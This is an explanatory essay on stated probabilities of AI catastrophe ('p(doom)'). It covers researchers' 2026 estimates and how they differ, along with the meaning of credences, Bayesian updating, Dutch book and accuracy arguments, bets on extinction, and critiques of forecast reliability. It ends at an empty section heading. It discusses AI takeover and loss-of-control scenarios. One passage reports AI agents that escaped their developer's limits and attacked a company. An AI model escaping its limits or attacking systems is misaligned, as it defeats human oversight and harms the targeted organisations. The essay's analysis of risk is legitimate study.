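# Credences about AI catastrophe: what a stated probability means and how it should change

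## Credences and the dispute over the probability of AI catastrophe

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a number from 0 to 1 that obeys the rules of probability. A credence of 0 means certainty that the claim is false, and 1 means certainty that it is true. AI researchers have for years stated their credences about AI catastrophe, which covers outcomes in which AI kills everyone, kills a large share of humanity, or permanently takes control away from people. The informal name for such a number is p(doom). Prominent people have given figures from 0 to 99.99%, and there is no agreed method for producing them.

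### The dispute of autumn 2026

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe reached a wide public in the second week of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that accused both of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), publicly backed Coxon. In a post quoted in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and gave a personal estimate of ">10% within the next decade".

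The BBC then asked Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, about that figure. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he said (quoted in The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning*, 2026), adding that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's 10% as "not grounded on science" in an interview covered in Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026).

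Hinton replied in October. He told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that people would not get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) relays the exchange. Most people would also stay off a bus with a 1% chance of crashing, so Hinton's argument needs only a lower bound on the risk, and the comparison still works even though he admits that 10% is a guess. It will not persuade a critic who thinks the lower bound is also a guess.

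Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), putting "about a 50% chance" on everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI. Irving also called for a pause in AI development. Irving says the 50% is not precise and uses it to convey that several basic debates about the future and safety of AI remain open. Irving expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course.

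The mathematician Timothy Gowers read much of the same material and describes himself as "far too uncertain" to try to persuade anyone that a particular view is right (Gowers 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*). He still wants more people to take the problem seriously, and he mentions in passing that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is "not an extreme position" in some circles.

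### What the numbers are about

These people were mostly answering different questions, so they can't be reliably ranked from optimist to pessimist. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

Sources give Hinton's estimate as the probability of three different outcomes. In an interview that Fortune reported, he gave "10% to 20%" as the chance that AI systems "will take over". *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gives the same range for human extinction within three decades, and Scribner's report on Huang gives it for "societal collapse". AI systems could take over and leave people alive, and a society can collapse without anyone taking over, so a careful person might well assign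 each outcome a different probability.

The deadline attached to an estimate can also change as people repeat it. Hubinger's decade ends in 2036, but a column in The Irish Times, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), moved the end to 2030. Huang used the same year when he told CBS that the chance of AI ending the world by then was 0%, as Dina (2026) reported in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. The earlier date may have come from Coxon, who had written of people being killed before the end of the decade. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 did confuse the two researchers' statements, crediting Hubinger's figure to Coxon in *AI教父”辛顿* (2026). If a 10% risk were spread evenly across Hubinger's decade, the risk before the end of 2030 would be only about 4%, and lower still if the danger comes mainly from systems that nobody has built yet.

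Some forecasts are conditional. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, wrote in a statement quoted by Axios that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. This is a strong claim, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely people are to build superintelligence that way. Forecasts can also assume a particular policy. One expert survey that Scribner charts asked about catastrophic harm from 2025 to 2030 "under the current business path", which excludes the possibility that companies or governments change course. Irving's 50% seems to include that possibility, since Irving argues that human actions over the next two to ten years will settle the outcome.

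| Who | Figure | Outcome | By when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | Harford |
| Hinton | about 10% | human extinction | within a decade | The News International |
| Irving | about 50% | everyone dies | no date | Irving |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom", undefined | no date | Scribner |
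| Huang | 0% | AI ends the world | 2030 | Dina |
| A panel of AI forecasters | below 5% | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Harford |

Some of these figures can still be compared. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it has also killed a billion people by 2050, so Hubinger's estimate commits him to more than 10% on the question in the last row. The AI forecasters give less than 5% on that question, so they and Hubinger disagree. Hubinger and Irving may not disagree, because Irving names no date and his 50% is also "above 10%". Huang's zero doesn't strictly contradict Hubinger's estimate either, because Hubinger could in principle place all of the danger after 2030.

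### The probability behind the arguments

Those comparisons depend on the rules of probability, which distinguish a credence from a mood. A person with credence 0.3 in rain tomorrow must have credence 0.7 in no rain, and cannot have more than 0.3 in rain and wind together, because every day with both is a day with rain. The rules limit which credences a person can hold at the same time, but don't determine whether the credence in rain should be 0.3.

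A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. The usual notation is P(A | B), read "the probability of A given B", and the definition is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Suppose it snows on 20 of 100 winter mornings. A bus runs late on 15 of the snowy mornings and on 24 of the other 80. The probability that the bus is late given snow is 15/20, or 0.75. People often confuse this with the probability of snow given that the bus is late, which is 15/39, or about 0.38.

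The overall probability of a late bus is the average of the conditional ones, each weighted by the probability of its condition:

P(late) = 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.39.

The same rule applies to p(doom). Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, and that catastrophe by then has a 30% chance if it arrives and a 2% chance if it does not. Their overall credence is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16. They could tell one interviewer 30% and another 16% without changing their mind, because the first figure assumes that superintelligence arrives and the second does not.

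An overall probability of catastrophe also averages over possible policies. Suppose someone who wants a pause in AI development puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% with a pause and 60% without one, and the chance of a pause at 25%. Their overall probability is then 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.50. These inputs are invented, but anyone with an overall figure of 50% is committed to some set of inputs that average to it. A government deciding whether to impose a pause would learn far more from the 20% and the 60% than from the 50%.

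Bayes' rule gives the new credence in a hypothesis H after a person learns some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

In the bus example, someone indoors with the curtains drawn has credence 0.20 in snow. They then hear that the bus is late, and by the rule their credence should rise to 0.75 × 0.20 / 0.39, or about 0.38. The news is evidence for snow because lateness is two and a half times as probable with snow as without it. If the bus were late equally often in all weathers, the news should leave their credence at 0.20.

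In the interview in which he answered Huang, Hinton said that only a few years earlier people had dismissed as science fiction the idea that rogue AI agents would communicate with one another, and that all of it had since come true. Constantin reports that the Guardian presented his remarks in the context of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits. How much such an attack should raise anyone's credence in catastrophe depends on how much more probable it was in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not, regardless of how frightening it was.

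Bayes' rule also implies that evidence can never change a credence of zero. If P(H) is 0, the right-hand side is 0 whatever the evidence, so a person whose credence really is zero would stay at zero even after seeing the catastrophe begin. Huang presumably meant that the probability is too small to bother with. That is a respectable position, but a different one, because evidence can raise a very small credence.

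The last distinction is between an average and a median. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. "Expected" here means the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability, which is one thousandth of a world population of more than eight billion. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the cut makes no difference, and in the remaining one it saves everybody. The median is the middle result when the cases are ranked by lives saved, which here is zero.

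The average of a group's forecasts can differ from the median. If five people give probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 72%, the average is 20% and the median is 5%, and a reporter could present either as the group's view.

### Four separate disagreements

People who argue about p(doom) are often arguing about different things. Some doubt that the number means anything. Huang's complaint that 10% is not grounded in science can be read as this kind of doubt. If a probability has to be a frequency, the 10% doesn't measure anything, because nobody can rerun the century and count the extinctions.

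Hinton instead doubts that such figures are reliable. He told CNN in August, in remarks that Scribner quotes, that anyone who offers one is "just making a wild guess". This objection assumes that the number means something, because a guess can be wild only if there is a correct answer it could be far from. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, also calls every estimate a wild guess, but he makes a probability judgment himself when he ranks p(doom) as "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". An article in Scientific American describes forecasts of 0 to 10% for extinction by 2100 and reports its authors' scepticism about the value of such predictions for policymaking.

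A person could accept that a stated probability is meaningful, and even that it is the best available, and still object to giving a single number. Axios observes that inside an AI lab, 10% can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty". But 10% is also the right credence that a fair ten-sided die will land on seven, even for someone who knows everything relevant about the die. A reader can't tell from the figure alone how much the person giving it knows. Irving's refusal to claim precision is one response to this problem. Hinton's response, in the interview with Fortune, was to give a range so wide that it is easy to defend but hard to use. He said that the probability of a takeover is very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%.

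The remaining disagreement is about how far a credence should move as evidence arrives, and whether the person who holds it should be able to predict the move. Hinton's public statements show how easily a revision can go unnoticed. According to 凤凰网's report of the interview, he told the BBC that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer. In 2025 his 10–20% estimate covered three decades, which comes to roughly 3–7% for the first ten years if the risk is spread evenly. By September 2026 he was calling 10% reasonable for a single decade. The headline number had hardly changed, but the risk he was willing to assign to the next ten years had risen, possibly by a factor of two or three.

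## What a probability can mean for an event that happens once or never

The rules of probability apply equally to degrees of belief, the share of mornings with snow, and areas on a map. So if AI catastrophe is said to have a 10% chance, one can reasonably ask what the 10% measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) groups the answers under three concepts. A probability can be a feature of the physical world, the degree to which some evidence supports a claim, or somebody's confidence in it.

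### Frequencies and physical chances

Frequentists identify the probability of an outcome with how often it occurs in some class of cases. In the simplest version, these are cases that actually happen, so anyone can check a probability by counting. That suits insurers and casinos, but it gives strange results for events that happen once. If someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down, the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, however well balanced the coin was. Human extinction can happen at most once, so its frequency must also be 0 or 1, and on this account it can't have a probability of 10%.

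Some frequentists, including Richard von Mises, define probability instead as the limit that the frequency would approach over an endless series of trials. Von Mises accepted that single cases then have no probability, and wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". He would presumably have thought the same of p(doom). But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a series of trials has to be infinite to have a limit, so by his standard the phrase is also meaningless for a billion people.

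In *On the Probability Concept* (1933), the statistician Bruno de Finetti made a related objection. The first thousand billion trials could come out any way without changing the limiting frequency, and those are the only trials anyone will ever care about. He imagined a country where infant mortality falls towards zero forever. The limiting frequency of infant death there is zero, but no insurer could ignore the many infants who die in the meantime.

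Frequentists also have to choose which class of cases to count. A man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether one counts men, non-smokers or philosophy professors. For AI, one could count new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, or meetings between a more capable species and a less capable one, which have often gone badly for the less capable. The two counts give very different answers, and frequentism offers no way to choose between them.

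Karl Popper wanted to assign probabilities to single events, such as the decay of one radium atom, so he treated probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. If such tendencies exist for one-off events, "a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" means that the present state of the world has a tendency of strength 0.1 to lead to one. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that nobody can test such claims, since a single outcome is compatible with any tendency between 0 and 1.

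Many people who state a p(doom) are probably expressing their own uncertainty rather than estimating a physical tendency. Someone might think that undiscovered facts already determine whether current training methods will produce a superintelligence that people can control. On that view, the physical chance of catastrophe is close to either 0 or 1, and a p(doom) of 10% is the weight the person gives to its being close to 1.

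### Support from evidence and degrees of belief

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that people can ask how probable a hypothesis is on present evidence without asking about frequencies or anyone's confidence. In a murder inquiry, the evidence may point strongly to one suspect even if every detective is irrationally certain that another did it. On this view, "a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" means that the available evidence supports catastrophe to degree 0.1. This fits the way people argue about p(doom), because it implies that if Hubinger and the panel of AI forecasters give different probabilities on the same evidence, at least one of them is wrong.

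The correct figure is hard to find. Laplace proposed that if something has happened N times in a row, the probability that it happens again is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which leaves 1/(N + 2) for a first failure. If we apply this rule to humanity surviving its own inventions, the result depends on what we count. Counting eight major technologies so far gives a 10% chance that the ninth is fatal, while counting 998 inventions gives 0.1% for the next. Rudolf Carnap built a far more careful system, but it contains an adjustable constant for how quickly to learn from experience, and nobody has shown which value is correct. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who did most to found the subjective account, said he could not perceive the relations of support that such systems are meant to capture.

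The blogger Scott Alexander argues in the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that a person who knows nothing about whether AI can destroy the world should say 50%. He adds that people who find this absurd do so because they know quite a lot, for instance that most technologies don't destroy the world. His explanation of their reaction seems right, but the 50% is doubtful because it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Equal shares for catastrophe and no catastrophe make it 50%. If the possibilities are instead that everyone dies, that people live on under the permanent control of AI, and that neither happens, equal shares make catastrophe 67% likely. Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani also attack the 50% claim in their podcast reply, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, without defending frequentism.

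For Ramsey and de Finetti, a probability is a particular person's degree of belief, so someone who says "10%" is describing their own confidence. This gives the number a clear meaning for any claim, including claims about events that can't recur. The drawback is that no number is uniquely correct, so two people with the same evidence can hold credences of 1% and 20% without either having made a mistake. De Finetti compared probability theory to logic, which we can use to derive "Socrates is a snake" from "Socrates is a tree" and "trees are snakes", but not to determine whether Socrates was a tree.

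Many subjectivists add further requirements. One is that a person who knows the physical chance of an event, and nothing else relevant, should adopt that chance as their credence. Another is that credences should follow known frequencies. So a subjectivist can make full use of the record of past technologies as evidence about AI, but does not take the probability to be a measure of that record.

### Betting prices and the Dutch book argument

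If 10% is a degree of belief, something should distinguish a person who holds it from a person whose degree of belief is 20%. De Finetti looked for the difference in the bets they would accept. Suppose a bet pays 100 lire if an event occurs, and someone regards 30 lire as the fair price, at which they would buy or sell it. Their degree of belief in the event is then 0.30. The event doesn't have to be repeatable, but it must be possible to bet on it.

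He then asked which sets of prices are consistent. A match can end in a win, a draw or a loss, and somebody prices bets on the three at 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30. A competitor can buy all three for 90 lire and collect 100 whatever the result. If the prices are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, the competitor sells all three for 110 and pays out 100. The sure profit disappears only when the prices add up to 1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book, and Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, lays out the argument that philosophers have built on it:

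1. A person's credences match their betting prices.
2. If a set of betting prices breaks the rules of probability, there is a Dutch book at those prices.
3. If there is a Dutch book at someone's prices, a bookmaker could make them lose money whatever happens.
4. Anyone who is open to such a loss is irrational.

So a person whose credences break the rules of probability is irrational. Hájek adds that the argument has a gap as it stands, because people who obey the rules might be open to sure losses too, in which case the threat of such losses would be no reason to obey. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently closed the gap in 1955 by proving that prices which obey the rules never permit a Dutch book.

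Critics accept the mathematics but dispute each of the other premises. Someone who needs a dollar for the bus home may gamble at terrible odds to get it, so their prices don't match their credences. Two bets that each pay half the fare may be nearly worthless separately but valuable together, whereas the argument assumes that a package of bets is worth the sum of its parts. A person who expects the bookmaker to exploit them can also decline to bet. The philosopher David Christensen objects that even a real loss would show only that inconsistent credences are imprudent, which doesn't make them bad as beliefs. They would also be very imprudent if a Bayesian Thought Police tortured everyone who held them.

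I think most defenders would agree that the best reply is to treat the lost money as a symptom of a fault in the person's opinions, which exists even if no bookmaker ever finds them. Someone might have credence 0.3 in AI catastrophe and 0.8 in no catastrophe. Two bets that each pay one dollar, one on each outcome, together guarantee a dollar. This person would pay $1.10 for the two bets but only $1.00 for a guaranteed dollar. Ramsey wrote that such a person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the Dutch book only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show with it.

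### Bets on the end of the world

An ordinary bet can't measure anyone's credence in extinction, because a winner wouldn't live to spend the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who bet that the world would end during the solar eclipse of August 1999 and stood to win a million pounds. Nobody should pay anything for that bet, however likely they think the end is.

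The usual solution is for the doubter to pay the believer X dollars now, and for the believer to repay $100 on an agreed date if the world survives. Suppose the doubter's credence in catastrophe by that date is 1% and the believer's is 20%, and that both value a dollar then as much as a dollar now. The doubter expects to get back 0.99 × $100 = $99 on average, and so will pay up to $99. The believer expects to repay 0.80 × $100 = $80, and so will accept anything above $80. Both should therefore agree to any X between 80 and 99.

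Most people would rather have money now than in ten years. At a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of 4%, a dollar grows to $1.48 over ten years (1.04¹⁰), so a certain $100 at the end is worth $67.56 today. The doubter's limit falls to about $67 and the believer's to about $54. If the two settle on $60, an observer who ignores interest will conclude that the believer's credence is at least 40%, when it is 20%.

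In general, if the doubter pays X now against a repayment of R after n years, and the real interest rate is r, the believer comes out ahead by their own lights if their credence in catastrophe is above

1 − X(1 + r)ⁿ / R.

Two people have accepted such bets from the economist Bryan Caplan. In January 2017 he paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early voice on the dangers of AI, who owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the full terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, so he would win even if AI had permanently taken over but left people alive there. Caplan (2026), *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes the second bet, in which he paid Greg Colbourn $250 against an inflation-adjusted $500 on the same date. The formula gives the lowest credence at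 which each bet makes financial sense for the believer.

| Real interest rate | Yudkowsky (13 years) | Colbourn (about 4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

Yudkowsky's acceptance is thus compatible with almost any credence. Caplan called their bet mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money by 2030 without betting. Colbourn's acceptance is more informative, because doubling money in four years takes a return of about 19% a year. But his acceptance gives only a minimum for his credence, and it gives that only if he took the bet for the money.

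Yudkowsky commented under Caplan's announcement of their bet that it "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". He had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, and he wanted to exploit this pattern by getting Caplan to bet on the world's survival. This was at least partly a joke, but it shows how a side benefit can make the price someone accepts for a bet differ from their credence.

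Another commenter, Scott Sumner, asked how the bet differs from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. His objection holds if both parties can save and borrow at the same rate, say 4%. The doubter can then deposit $67.56 to have $100 in ten years, and a catastrophe would wipe out the deposit just as it would wipe out the bet. The believer can borrow $67.56 and owe $100 in ten years, and a catastrophe would cancel that debt too. So the doubter should pay no more than $67.56 and the believer should accept no less, whatever their credences are. The range from $54 to $67 exists only if the believer can't borrow at 4%. A bank that charges 10% would lend only about $39 against the same $100, which would make the doubter's $60 a good offer.

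Caplan thinks that people who expect catastrophe should be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and he has never met one who claims to be doing so. This is a fair challenge to someone nearly certain of extinction by 2030, but a much weaker one to Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade. A 10% chance of never having to repay a ten-year loan is worth about as much as a cut in its interest rate from 4% to 2.9%, and few people would borrow heavily because of such a cut.

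### Scoring credences by their accuracy

Some philosophers defend the rules of probability without mentioning money. They count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and they judge a credence by how close it comes. The Brier score is the square of the gap:

score = (r − o)²,

where r is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives AI catastrophe 10% scores 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't.

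The Brier score is proper, which means that forecasters expect to do best by reporting their real credence. Suppose a person's real credence is c and they state r. The score they expect is

c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r² = (r − c)² + c(1 − c).

The last term doesn't depend on r, and (r − c)² is smallest when r equals c, so people get their lowest expected score by stating their real credence. Someone with a real credence of 10% expects a score of 0.090 for saying 10%, 0.098 for saying 1% and 0.250 for saying 50%. Other rules that look reasonable can favor a false answer. If the penalty were the absolute difference between r and o, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.1 + 0.8r, which is lowest at r = 0, so they would do best by saying there is no risk.

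The Brier score also penalises inconsistency. The person in the earlier example has credences of 0.3 in catastrophe and 0.8 in no catastrophe. Their total score for the two claims is 0.7² + 0.8² = 1.13 if catastrophe comes and 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would have scored 1.125 and 0.125. These scores are lower, and therefore better, by 0.005 in either case, so the person can tell that the first pair is worse without knowing anything about AI.

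On a graph with one credence on each axis, the pairs that add up to 1 form a straight line, and the truth lies at one of its ends. The person's pair lies off the line, and moving it straight onto the line brings it closer to both ends. James Joyce proved a general version in 1998, extending a theorem of de Finetti's. If credences break the rules of probability, then for any measure of distance with certain intuitive properties, there is a set of credences that obeys the rules and is closer to the truth whatever happens.

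This answers Christensen's complaint, because being further from the truth is a defect in a belief, not just in someone's finances. But the argument depends on how we measure distance from the truth. If we add up the gaps without squaring them, the two pairs tie, at 1.5 with a catastrophe and 0.5 without one, and the argument fails. Its defenders therefore need a reason to prefer measures like Brier's, and a reasonable start is that the unsquared gap rewards dishonest forecasts.

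Extinction removes the practical incentive that scoring gives forecasters to report their real credences. The theorem still holds, because how close a credence is to the truth doesn't depend on whether anyone survives to calculate the score. But people will only read scores in worlds where humanity survives, and there the score is r². A forecaster who cares about their published record should therefore report 0%, whatever they believe. The problem is smaller for outcomes such as the death of a tenth of humanity, because there would still be people to calculate and read the scores.

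### Consistent credences and good ones

Neither the Dutch book argument nor the accuracy argument favours 20% over 1%. Both figures obey the rules of probability as long as the person assigns the remaining probability to no catastrophe. The 1% forecast gets the better Brier score if no catastrophe happens, and the 20% forecast gets the better score if one does. A person could pick either number at random and still meet the conditions of every theorem above.

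Calibration is a better measure of a forecast's quality, and it brings frequencies back in. Alexander describes Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, giving a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached. There is only one Biden presidency to observe, but about 17% of all the various things to which the team gives 17% happen. So a number for a one-off event can belong to a series made up of the forecaster's own predictions. Von Mises would not have been satisfied, because he wanted a series of similar events, but an oil trader who relied on the team's figures would still do better over time than one who added five points to each of them.

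A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A second forecaster says 60% on 40 of those days, of which 24 are wet, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 are wet. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a better average Brier score (0.15 rather than 0.21, where lower is better) because their forecasts help distinguish wet days from dry ones.

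A forecasting record like Samotsvety's supports a probability for AI catastrophe only if skill at questions about impeachment carries over to questions about superintelligence. Alexander grants that people hold probabilities about AI less firmly than probabilities about politics, but he thinks they should still state them, because "unlikely" can cover both 5% and 25%, and people may want to act differently on each. This seems right as far as it goes. To remove the risk entirely, someone who cares only about expected losses should be willing to accept a loss up to a tenth as large as the catastrophe's if their credence is 10%, and up to a hundredth of that if it is 0.1%.

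Alexander also defends replying to an argument by citing Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, who has put the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI at 20%. He compares this to mentioning that climatologists believe in global warming, because either way the listener learns that well-informed people have reasons worth looking up. How far the listener should move towards 20% depends on how good those reasons are and how good a judge Bengio is. Whether Bengio's credences are consistent hardly matters here, since someone who says 0.1% can have equally consistent credences.

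## The argument that the estimates are too unreliable to guide policy

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that a one-off event can have a probability. They don't mind if academics or companies try to forecast human extinction from AI, but they object to governments acting on the results. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody can justify any particular figure to a sceptic, and that policymakers who hear one tend to assume it has been justified.

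Critics charge that the numbers are unreliable and that they mislead people. Neither charge implies that the numbers are meaningless, though critics often use that word. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) a "meaningless prediction" and "a hunch with a percent sign", but the objection is that no data support it, which would make it unreliable. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, comes closer to showing that the numbers are meaningless by asking what hazard "AI" refers to and which outcomes could be "similarly bad" to extinction. If nobody can say what would count as the outcome, 10% is not the probability of anything. Defining the outcome and setting a deadline solves that problem, but the forecast can still be unreliable.

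### Frequencies, theories and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past frequencies, a theory of the process, or judgement alone. Insurers use frequencies, so they must choose which past cases to count (the reference class). This is a minor problem for them, because a different set of similar drivers might change the estimated risk of an accident by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, notes that a Greek exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

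People have tried to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI by comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main things in doubt.

They concede that this is a difference of degree, since no event has one correct reference class. Governments already have to think about nuclear escalation, where the record consists of one war in which a country used nuclear weapons and several close calls. A large reference class doesn't guarantee a useful estimate either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a data set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the chance of an attack falls steadily as the number of deaths rises. Extending the trend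 to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the trend holds over three orders of magnitude and the extension covers seven more, so a very slight bend in the line could make the answer a thousand times smaller. The example supports the doubts about AI estimates, but it also suggests that estimates of other extinction risks can have similar problems.

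Narayanan and Kapoor think theory works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. But as titotal points out, even this theory doesn't cover the human response, and nobody can reliably estimate whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid. For AI, some researchers have tried to work out how much computation a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this comparison much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address loss of control.

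*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen et al., 2026) classifies the ways in which humanity could survive and uses the classification to roughly estimate p(doom). The method starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asks what could prevent it. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, writes in a commentary that this divides up the possibilities better and so leads to better justified probabilities. Suppose there are four ways to be saved. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the previous ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is about 66%. The structure helps two people find where they disagree, but they still have to estimate each chance of failure by judgement.

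Multiplying many probabilities together can give a misleading estimate if the steps are wrongly treated as independent. An example from titotal is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, and 0.5⁶ is just under 2%. He likely overlooked that a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than they first seemed, and so has a better than even chance at the later ones. The same mistake makes catastrophe look too unlikely when an estimate multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails, because whatever defeats one safeguard may well defeat the next.

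That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasters' written explanations contained few quantitative models and a lot of speculation that anybody might engage in. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the forecasters' hunches are no more credible than anyone else's.

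Defenders of forecasting answer that it is easier to hold people to explicit hunches than to vague ones. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and a believer puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that AI agents will black out a national power grid in the next five years, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 1 in 200 if that happened. The believer sees an 80% chance of the blackout and, having expected it, would raise their estimate only to 10.2%. Five years later, one of them will look much better informed about AI than the other. If they had said only "very unlikely" and "a serious danger", both could claim afterwards to have been right. Forecasters can give probabilities alongside written scenarios and qualitative predictions.

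### Measuring skill at rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record is not enough reason to trust a forecast that comes without an explanation. If someone who is excellent at calling elections announced that aliens will land within a year, they say, nobody should change their mind about aliens. They add that a record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks, even on questions suited to forecasting.

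Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. F always states the true probability of an event. G does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. G does worse only on events with a true probability p below 1%, where its expected Brier score is worse by (0.01 − p)². The difference averages about 0.00003 on those events and 0.0000003 over all events, while luck typically moves the score on a single event by about 0.2. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each need to forecast on the order of a trillion events before F had a 95% chance of the better score, and they call such exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable".

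That conclusion is too strong. The trillion comes from having F and G forecast different events, so that differences in luck hide the gap between them, and from including the 99% of events that can't distinguish them. If they answer the same questions, and we count only those with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand questions are enough. More simply, if someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, that person is probably exaggerating, because if the forecasts were accurate, at least one event would happen 95% of the time. The problem remains for very small risks, since checking a forecast of one in a million would take millions of questions. But the more serious obstacle to trusting a 1% forecast about AI is the one about aliens, that nobody knows whether skill on the 300 questions carries over to AI.

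Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the bias is. Their other reason is based on the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. They infer that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range.

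The score rewards a higher number than many people would expect, but it doesn't distort the forecaster's credence. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The middle value is 0.1%, but the average is about 3.4%. By the rules of probability, the average is the forecaster's credence, and a proper scoring rule rewards reporting it. In a note, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value may better match what we intuitively mean by a person's true belief, but a forecaster who bet at that value would expect to lose money.

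### Why the estimates vary so much

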